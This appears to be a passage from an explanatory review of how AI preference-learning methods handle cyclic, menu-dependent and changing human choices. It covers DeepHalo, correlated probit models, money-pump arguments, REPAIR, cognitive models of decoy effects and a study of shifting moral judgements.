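Mixing also makes little sense when the cycle appears only because of which annotators were sampled. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three annotators, the chance that one response beats all the others falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of responses n grows. The proof covers populations in which some responses are better than others. A small panel would then often lead the system to randomise because of who happened to be on it, even though the wider population has a clear favourite.

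A further objection is that the system in the worked example produces B one time in six, although 90% of people prefer A to B. The mix also only ties with a system that always produces A, since people would prefer each of them half the time. Its advantage is that a rival can't beat it by always offering C. This matters in a contest between two systems, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees one answer, and no rival is choosing another to beat it.

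If a single person's preferences are cyclic, that person would prefer another response to whichever one the system draws. Drawing at random from the mix avoids favouring one part of the cycle but gives the person no reason to accept the result. Two patients in the same position could get different advice about medical treatment purely by chance.

### Utilities that depend on the menu

Nash learning starts from choices between pairs, so it does not learn from people how a third option changes a choice. Menu models address this by letting an option's utility depend on what else is available. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, build on a formula that divides the utility of option A on menu M into several parts:

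u(A | M) = v(A) + Σ v(A; B) + Σ v(A; B, C) + …

The first term is A's utility on its own. The next sum adds an adjustment for each other option B on the menu, and the sum after that adds one for each pair of other options. The choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula for larger menus, with u(A | M) in place of A's score. If all the adjustments are zero, this is the ordinary logit model, and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds.

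In the earlier example, people split evenly between a target and its rival, so the two start with equal utilities. Adding a decoy changes the shares to 60% for the target, 38% for the rival and 2% for the decoy. Raising the target's utility by 0.46 when the decoy is present gives the new odds of 60 to 38, because exp(0.46) is about 1.58. For a similarity effect, the adjustment is negative and applies to the option that resembles the new one. For a compromise effect, it is positive and applies to the middle option when both extremes are present.

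It is impossible to tell from choices alone which option's utility changed, because lowering the rival's utility by 0.46 would give the same shares as raising the target's by 0.46. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate how an added option changes the difference between two utilities, which can be identified from the data.

The formula can fit any choice probabilities if it includes every possible adjustment, but it then needs far too many terms: 512 for each option in a set of ten. Earlier models kept only the adjustments for single options. DeepHalo uses a neural network to calculate the adjustments from features such as price and travel time. Each layer summarises the whole menu and uses that summary to adjust every option. In the basic version, each extra layer allows adjustments that involve one more option, so researchers can choose how complicated the menu effects may be by setting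 the number of layers.

Zhang and colleagues first fitted DeepHalo to invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up each get half the choices when offered together, but adding Pepsi cuts Coke's share to 1% and leaves 7-Up at 50%. The fitted model correctly represented Pepsi as lowering Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's.

They then tested it on real choices held out from training. The table gives the average prediction penalty, where lower is better. The middle column shows RUMnet, a neural network that represents random utility models with tastes that don't depend on the menu.

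| Choices | Logit | RUMnet | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 0.774 | not tested | 0.748 |
| San Francisco shopping trips | 1.726 | not tested | 1.526 |
| San Francisco work trips | 0.948 | not tested | 0.807 |
| London travel | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.643 |
| Expedia hotel searches | 2.624 | 2.578 | 2.526 |

Of the methods in this section, DeepHalo has the best evidence that it improves predictions of human choices. Its improvement over RUMnet is the most informative, because random utility models can already explain similarity effects, but it is modest. The typical probability given to the option people chose was 51% with RUMnet and 53% with DeepHalo for London travel, and 7.6% and 8.0% for Expedia. For the San Francisco shopping trips, adjustments involving at most two other options fitted the data almost as well as the full model.

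However, better predictions do not prove that the menu changed anyone's preferences, because the menus were not assigned at random. Travellers who have the option of driving may differ from those who don't, and a hotel search can reveal what sort of customer is searching. A model that uses the whole menu can learn these differences between people even if nobody's preferences depend on the menu. Zhang and colleagues did not test DeepHalo on an experiment with designed decoys, which would separate the two explanations. The model can preserve a decoy effect, but these results don't show that it has learned one from people.

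### Correlated tastes

Some violations of IIA can occur even when utilities don't depend on the menu. In the café, coffee keeps half the customers when a second tea is added, because people who like one tea also like the other. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a random utility model that allows such correlations, the correlated probit. Its utilities follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each option and a correlation for each pair of options.

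Pairwise choices are not enough to learn these correlations. Suppose coffee and the two teas have the same average utility. In any pair, each option then wins half the time, whatever the correlations. A menu of all three separates the possibilities. If the utilities have equal variance, coffee's is independent of the others, and the teas have correlation ρ, coffee's share is

¼ + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π.

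This is 33% if the teas are unrelated, 45% if ρ is 0.9, and 50% if they are perfect substitutes. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from pairs are not enough, even when the averages differ, but that choices from menus of three are. The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Most language model developers collect only choices from pairs, so their data cannot identify these correlations.

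The researchers tested the correlated model on ratings or rankings of jokes, films and sushi. Given a person's ranking of four items, it had to predict which of two others the person preferred. Training on choices from three options gave clearly better results than training on pairs. Among Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings, for example, accuracy rose from 56% to 61%. But the ordinary logit model, which ignores the four-item ranking, also scored 61%. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point. The correlated model's clearest gain over the logit model was on a dataset in which everyone had ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, where it scored 68% rather than 66%.

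In the correlated probit, as in the mixture Bradley-Terry model, apparent inconsistency comes from variation in tastes. The model can reproduce a similarity effect but not a decoy effect that violates regularity. It also can't reproduce a majority cycle, because in any pair the option with the higher average utility is chosen more than half the time. If people's choices contain such a cycle, the fitted model replaces it with a consistent ordering, much as a single score does.

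The correlations matter more for deciding what to offer. Under the logit model, the best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. Under the correlated probit, sea urchin replaced one of the tunas. Sea urchin divides opinion but tends to appeal to people who like tuna less, so more people found their favourite on the menu.

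## Which inconsistencies are mistakes, and how they can be corrected

A model that can represent cycles and menu effects will keep them, including any that people would regret. A developer who wants to remove only the mistakes must be able to identify them. The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are a mistake is that they can cost a person money and give her nothing in return.

### The money pump

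The ornament buyer prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Suppose she has box 1 and £10, and would pay £1 to swap any box for one she prefers. A trader offers her three swaps in turn.

| The trader offers | She then holds | Her money |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | box 1 | £10 |
| box 3 for box 1 and £1 | box 3 | £9 |
| box 2 for box 3 and £1 | box 2 | £8 |
| box 1 for box 2 and £1 | box 1 | £7 |

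She wanted each swap, but she ends up with the box she started with and £3 less, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. An AI system that bought and sold on someone's behalf could lose much more, because a trader's software could repeat the offers thousands of times.

This pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If the buyer knows about all three offers, she can see that taking box 2 will lead her to buy back box 1 and end with £7. She would rather keep box 3 and £9, so she refuses the second offer, having paid only £1 for a swap she wanted.

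A different set of offers can catch her even when she looks ahead. Suppose she has no box yet, and the trader gives her these choices:

1. Buy box 1 for £1, or wait.
2. If she waited, take box 2 free, or wait again.
3. If she waited twice, take either box 3 or box 1 free.

At the last stage she would take box 3, because she prefers it to box 1. Knowing this, she would take box 2 at the second stage, because she prefers it to box 3. So at the first stage she is really choosing between box 1 for £1 and box 2 for nothing, and she pays the £1, even though she could have had box 1 for free by waiting twice.

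### What the money pump assumes

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits the philosopher Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive version of these arguments. Gustafsson first argues that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. His argument that rational preferences must also be transitive relies on completeness.

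The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the first step. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will pursue strategies worse than others available to it unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. Most of the cited theorems don't concern losses, and prove only that preferences have a utility representation if they meet certain conditions, including transitivity and completeness. The rest either constrain only beliefs or assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps do concern losses, but they depend on assumptions about how an agent trades.

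Completeness can fail when options are hard to compare. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone must choose between living in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and living securely in a country without political freedom. She may have no preference without being exactly indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding £100 to one option would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

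A trader might try to exploit the gap. Call the democratic country A, the secure one B, and the democratic country with an extra £100 A+. The trader offers her B for A+, then A for B, and if she accepts both swaps she has lost £100. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Thornley's answer is that she can refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. Because she gave up A+, she refuses A and keeps B. This rule never makes her act against a preference, since she doesn't prefer A to B.

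This rule helps the ornament buyer less. Following it in the three-stage offer, she would wait twice and then refuse box 3, because she has already turned down box 2, which she prefers to box 3. She would take box 1 and save £1, but only by acting against her preference for box 3 over box 1. Thornley's proof that the rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive. The reply is therefore a weaker defence of people with firm cyclic preferences than of people who can't compare two options.

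The distinction matters for correction because a gap in someone's preferences can look like a cycle in the data. Suppose the same person picks at random between A and B, and between B and A+, but always takes A+ over A. Because she chooses A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires her to choose A over A+ at least half the time, but she never does. An algorithm that enforced this condition would "correct" choices that were not mistakes.

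Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite an argument that competition between traders eliminates money pumps, and results showing that perfectly consistent choice can require an impractical amount of computation. Accepting an occasional small loss may be better than checking every choice against all the others. Baumann goes further in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), arguing that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. His argument assumes that the value of a difference is not proportional to its size, which is also how regret theory produces cycles.

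Even a successful money pump doesn't show which preference is mistaken. The buyer could stop it by giving up any one of her three preferences, and her losses are the same whichever of them is wrong.

### Good reasons to respond to the menu

Some menu effects are hard to regard as mistakes. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes nothing if only one is left in the basket, because she doesn't want to deprive anyone else, but takes one if there are two. Her polite choices violate regularity just as a decoy effect does, because adding the second apple raises the first apple's chance of being chosen.

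In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She would learn something about her host from the extra option.

One objection is that these examples describe the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while another remains are different acts, so a guest who ranks them differently is consistent. This is a fair account of the guest, but it makes consistency harder to test. If any detail of the menu can count as part of the option, no choice can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Someone has to decide which details matter, and that requires knowing about manners, aims or values. Sen similarly concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices themselves.

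A menu can also carry information about its options. In a 1957 example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken over steak, but switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs. Suppose the diner values chicken at 6 anywhere, and steak at 10 in a good restaurant but only 2 in a bad one. Suppose also that 40% of restaurants are good, and that frog's legs are on the menu at 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

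| Menu | Chance that the restaurant is good | Expected value of steak | Value of chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without frog's legs | 0.16 / 0.70 = 23% | 3.8 | 6 |
| With frog's legs | 0.24 / 0.30 = 80% | 8.4 | 6 |

The diner's tastes are the same in both rows. Only the evidence about the kitchen has changed.

The psychologists Johannes Müller-Trede, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have used this idea to explain several apparent inconsistencies. People often don't know what counts as a good score on an unfamiliar attribute, so they judge from the options in front of them. In one experiment, one job applicant had written 70 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and another had written only 10 but had better grades. People who saw both applicants offered the more experienced one a higher salary, but when each person saw only one applicant, the less experienced one got the higher offer.

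The people who saw different applicants also formed different estimates of how much experience was normal. When the researchers gave those estimates as background facts to new participants, who each judged one applicant, the reversal appeared again, so inferences from the menu were enough to produce it. An earlier study by Drazen Prelec and colleagues found that such inferences explain at least part of the decoy and compromise effects.

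Cycles can arise in the same way. Suppose someone judges what is normal from each pair she sees and only partly remembers the earlier pairs. Her choices can violate the triangle inequality even though she is responding sensibly to the information she has.

This defence doesn't cover Tversky's gambles, which came with a stated prize and a visible chance of winning, so a second gamble gave no further information about the first. A decoy is also a poor guide to the market if a seller added it only to make another product look good. A buyer can make a reasonable inference from it and still be manipulated. An AI system trained to ignore the menu would resist this manipulation, but it would also miss useful information, such as what frog's legs on a menu suggest about the kitchen.

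### Values behind the preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates each option by several standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, weighs those standards against each other, and then chooses. How she weighs them depends on the context, and sometimes she can't weigh them at all.

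On this view, a cycle may arise because a person weighed her values differently from one pair to the next. A corrected ranking would hide these differences and might settle questions she has left open. An AI system that acted on the ranking could steer her towards one kind of career or society before she had made up her mind.

They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost and one scale may represent their choices well. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose targeting the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. Developers would then ask whether an answer meets an agreed standard, without needing to ask which answer someone prefers overall.

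Judging answers by agreed standards, such as helpfulness and honesty, could reduce the number of cycles that arise because annotators switch criteria between pairs. But annotators can still contradict themselves about whether an answer is helpful or honest, and they may disagree over which standard should take priority when two conflict. Using agreed standards also changes what counts as an error, since a judgement can then be wrong even if it is consistent with all the annotator's other judgements.

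### Reversing the fewest choices

The simplest way to correct a cycle is to change as little as possible. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav represents preferences as a diagram with an arrow from each option to every option it beats. For every possible ranking, the method counts how many arrows it would have to add or delete to turn the original diagram into that ranking's diagram. It then picks the ranking that needs the fewest changes.

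In a cycle of three options, reversing any one preference produces a ranking, so three repairs tie. Counting individual choices uses more of the data. For example, suppose that in 100 choices for each pair, A beats B 90 times, B beats C 60 times and C beats A 60 times. Reversing the preference for A over B contradicts 90 choices, while reversing either of the others contradicts 60.

| Ranking | Majorities overruled | Choices overruled, out of 300 |
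|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 10 + 40 + 60 = 110 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 10 + 40 + 60 = 110 |
| A, C, B | C over A, B over C | 10 + 60 + 60 = 130 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 90 + 40 + 40 = 170 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 90 + 60 + 40 = 190 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 90 + 60 + 40 = 190 |

Two rankings still tie, one with C last and the other with C first. If one person had chosen B over C instead of C over B, the tie would break in favour of A, B, C. One choice in 300 could therefore determine whether a system that acted on the corrected ranking recommended C or avoided it.

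For random sets of preferences over four options, niplav found an average of about 3.4 equally small repairs, and the average tended to rise with more options. Checking every possible ranking also soon becomes impractical, because seven options have 5,040 rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million.

The method assumes that errors are rare, or at least that the least popular links in a cycle are the most likely to be errors. That is plausible for careless slips, but not when one faulty habit causes several errors. For example, if Tversky's employer really wanted the most intelligent applicant, her habit of ignoring small gaps in the scores made two of her three choices wrong. A method that looks for the smallest change will never find the ranking she wanted, because reversing one choice is enough to break the cycle and her ranking requires reversing two.

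The diagram also can't record a menu effect. An arrow can show a preference for A over B, but not that the preference reverses when C is available. Whoever draws the diagram must first decide that the menu doesn't matter, or treat "B when C is available" as a separate option.

In the comments on niplav's post, one reader suggested that people's views about their own preferences should help settle such conflicts, and another suggested that some edits could carry a higher penalty than others. Either approach would break ties, but someone would have to supply the views or the penalties.

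### Cleaning comparisons before training

REPAIR, a method from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, corrects the comparisons before a language model learns from them. It gives each response a rate:

rate = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

It then ranks the responses by this rate, discards the original comparisons, and generates new ones that all agree with the ranking. The ELSPR experiment instead deleted only the comparisons that formed cycles.

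In the worked example, the rates are 0.3 for A, 0 for C and −0.3 for B, so REPAIR ranks the responses A, C, B, as the Bradley-Terry fit did. Someone who later used the new comparisons would see C beating B every time, although 60% of the original choices favoured B.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons between summaries. In the original data, 98.4% of the sets of five summaries they sampled contained no cycles, but annotators had made only about six comparisons for each text, which left few chances for a cycle to appear. The researchers therefore created errors by reversing 10% of the labels at random, then trained Llama 3 8B on either the damaged data or the repaired data. They also trained a version on repaired data that included questions asking for the worse summary instead of the better one.

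| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same answer in both orders | Consistent when the question is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Damaged | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, with reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

REPAIR made the model's judgements more transitive and less dependent on the order of the summaries. But most of the improvement in transitivity came from training on any comparisons, even damaged ones. The repaired set was also about twice the size of the damaged one, which could account for some of the remaining improvement.

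The model became more consistent but not more accurate, since the column on agreement with people shows no change. One label in ten was wrong in the damaged data, so a method that found and fixed those errors might have brought the model closer to human judgements.

The test also suited the method, because the researchers had created the errors by reversing labels at random. REPAIR relies on the assumption that a response's overall record is a better guide than any single comparison, which is a good assumption when errors are random. But if people prefer B to C for a reason that doesn't apply to other pairs, REPAIR erases a real preference, and annotators have no chance to object because the correction follows an arithmetic rule.

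One argument for accepting this drawback is that other software may need consistent judgements. For example, sorting a long list by comparing two items at a time works properly only if the comparisons are transitive. Liu and colleagues report that more transitive models produce better rankings, but their evidence is weak. Phi-3-mini had no cycle in 92.8% of sets and GPT-3.5 had none in 82.5%, yet their rankings matched human scores almost equally well, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.335. Mistral 7B had no cycle in 95.1% of sets, but its correlation was only 0.28.

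### Asking the person

The person who made the choices may know which of them to change. *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers someone who accepts transitivity as a principle and discovers that her own preferences violate it. It argues that if she also believes some options really are better than others, her corrections should reflect those beliefs, not just restore consistency.

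A system could show the ornament buyer her three choices and let her compare all the boxes side by side. Once she sees the small colour differences she had missed, she may change her mind about one or more pairs, and the cycle may disappear without anyone having to choose a link to delete. A diner or a dinner guest could instead explain that the menu mattered, and then the system should leave the choices alone.

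McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) favour a similar approach to public policy. They propose helping people to reason well and leaving the outcome up to them, whereas the usual "nudge" exploits people's biases to steer them towards an outcome someone else has chosen. An assistant built on this principle would point out a contradiction and supply missing facts, but it wouldn't recommend how to resolve the contradiction.

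Asking the person leaves the decision with her, but it assumes that she has a view to uncover. Someone with a preferential gap may give an arbitrary answer just to get past the question, and the system would record it as a considered preference. Asking is also slow, since a person who has compared every pair of 20 responses has made 190 choices, which could contain hundreds of cycles of three.

A Condorcet cycle may contain no individual mistake to correct, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator's ranking is consistent. Showing the annotators the cycle then gives none of them a reason to change their own ranking, so the group needs a rule for settling disagreements.

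### Inferring preferences through a model of context effects

A researcher who knows how menus distort people's choices could try to infer what people want from those choices. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues do this in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, using a theory in which decoy effects come from sensible use of imperfect perception. In this theory, a person has only a rough estimate of each option's total value to her, and a rough impression of which option is better on each attribute or whether they are about the same. She combines the two and picks the option with the highest expected value.

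A simplified case shows why a decoy would help the target. Suppose someone is comparing three phones on two features, and thinks each phone's overall value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She sees that the target beats the decoy on both features, so the target, as the better of the two, has an expected value of ⅔. The rival is better than each of the others on one feature and worse on the other, so she learns nothing about its overall value, which she still expects to be ½. She therefore picks the target, even if the rival is just as good.

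The theory predicts choices from utilities, and the researchers reverse it to find the utilities and levels of perceptual error that make a person's actual choices most likely. The exact calculation is too slow, so they train neural networks to approximate it. They also test a combined version that borrows from an earlier model, the linear context logit, by letting the average attributes of the options on the menu change how much each attribute matters.

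The table gives the total prediction penalty on human choices held out from training, where lower is better.

| Choices | Bradley-Terry | Linear context logit | Cognitive model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

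The combined model had or tied for the lowest penalty on everything except cars. Its penalties were about 1% to 6% lower than Bradley-Terry's. It did especially well with little data. The researchers simulated asking 75 people up to 25 well-chosen questions about rental properties, using answers those people had already given. Both versions of the cognitive model predicted the remaining answers better than the other models did.

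The voting districts provide a more relevant test, because a model can predict choices without identifying what people want. People had repeatedly judged which of two districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked six larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues used each model to infer utilities from the paired judgments, then compared the resulting order with the rankings. On a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation, agreement was 0.62 for the cognitive model, 0.53 for the combined model, 0.29 for the linear context logit and 0.16 for Bradley-Terry. The cognitive model therefore put about 81% of pairs in the same order as the rankings, and Bradley-Terry about 58%.

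This test is the best evidence for any of these corrections because it compares the result with something other than the choices being corrected. But people saw the districts in pairs, so there was no third option and no decoy effect to remove. The gain must have come from a better account of how people compare two things. The inferred utilities also agreed with the rankings only after the researchers used their knowledge of how the model works to restrict its error settings. A comparable test on menus with decoys would be more informative.

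The method assumes that people have stable utilities and that the theory correctly describes how their choices depart from those utilities. Mindermann and Armstrong's proof implies that choices alone can't confirm this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a theory of limited but sensible reasoning may supply the missing assumption, because it restricts the errors people can plausibly make. Even so, the psychologists who write the theory decide which choices count as errors. Their theory would treat the dinner guest as having misjudged the value of an apple unless they included politeness in it.

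De Peuter and colleagues' networks also need menus of a fixed size, with each option described by a list of numerical attributes. To use them on chatbot answers, developers would have to describe each answer this way, and the model would still leave out how people read and interpret text.

### Moral judgements that change over time

All these corrections treat a person's choices as evidence of one set of preferences, but people may change their minds while researchers are collecting the data. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often this happens with moral judgements. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

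The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that the researchers repeated twice in every session. People changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person's reasons seemed to change. They split people at the median on how stable their answers were, and again on how well the models from successive sessions agreed.

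| Group | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | relied on fewer features |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | relied on fewer features |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | kept using many features |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | kept using many features, but changed their importance |

The same pattern of answers can come from careful thought or from inattention. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and stopped reading the other features, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide. People who kept changing how much weight they gave each feature may still have been forming a view, or may have been answering carelessly.

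The researchers argue that the changes weren't just random noise, because they were more common on difficult questions and among people who used more features. This evidence isn't conclusive, because random noise also reverses more answers when two patients seem almost equally deserving, and a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary between sessions even if the person doesn't.

The decline in predictive accuracy over time is somewhat better evidence of real change. For the least stable group, models trained on session one, three or four became less accurate as more time passed, though the trend for models trained on session two was not quite significant. Constant noise would not produce that decline, but growing carelessness might. Individually trained models also had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

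The right correction depends on the cause. If someone has reconsidered, developers can give more weight to her recent answers. Averaging all her answers would be a poor choice in this case because it could produce a policy halfway between her old and new views, a position she never held. If her attention wandered, developers can average her answers or use a training method that tolerates wrong labels. If she is still making up her mind, they can ask more questions and wait.

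Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices can't distinguish these cases, even with repeated questions over several sessions. They suggest asking people for their reasons and, if people seem to have settled views, showing them where their answers conflict. Reasons would help but wouldn't be proof, because some psychological theories hold that people usually construct their reasons after choosing. A convincing reason for a changed answer may therefore not be what caused the change.
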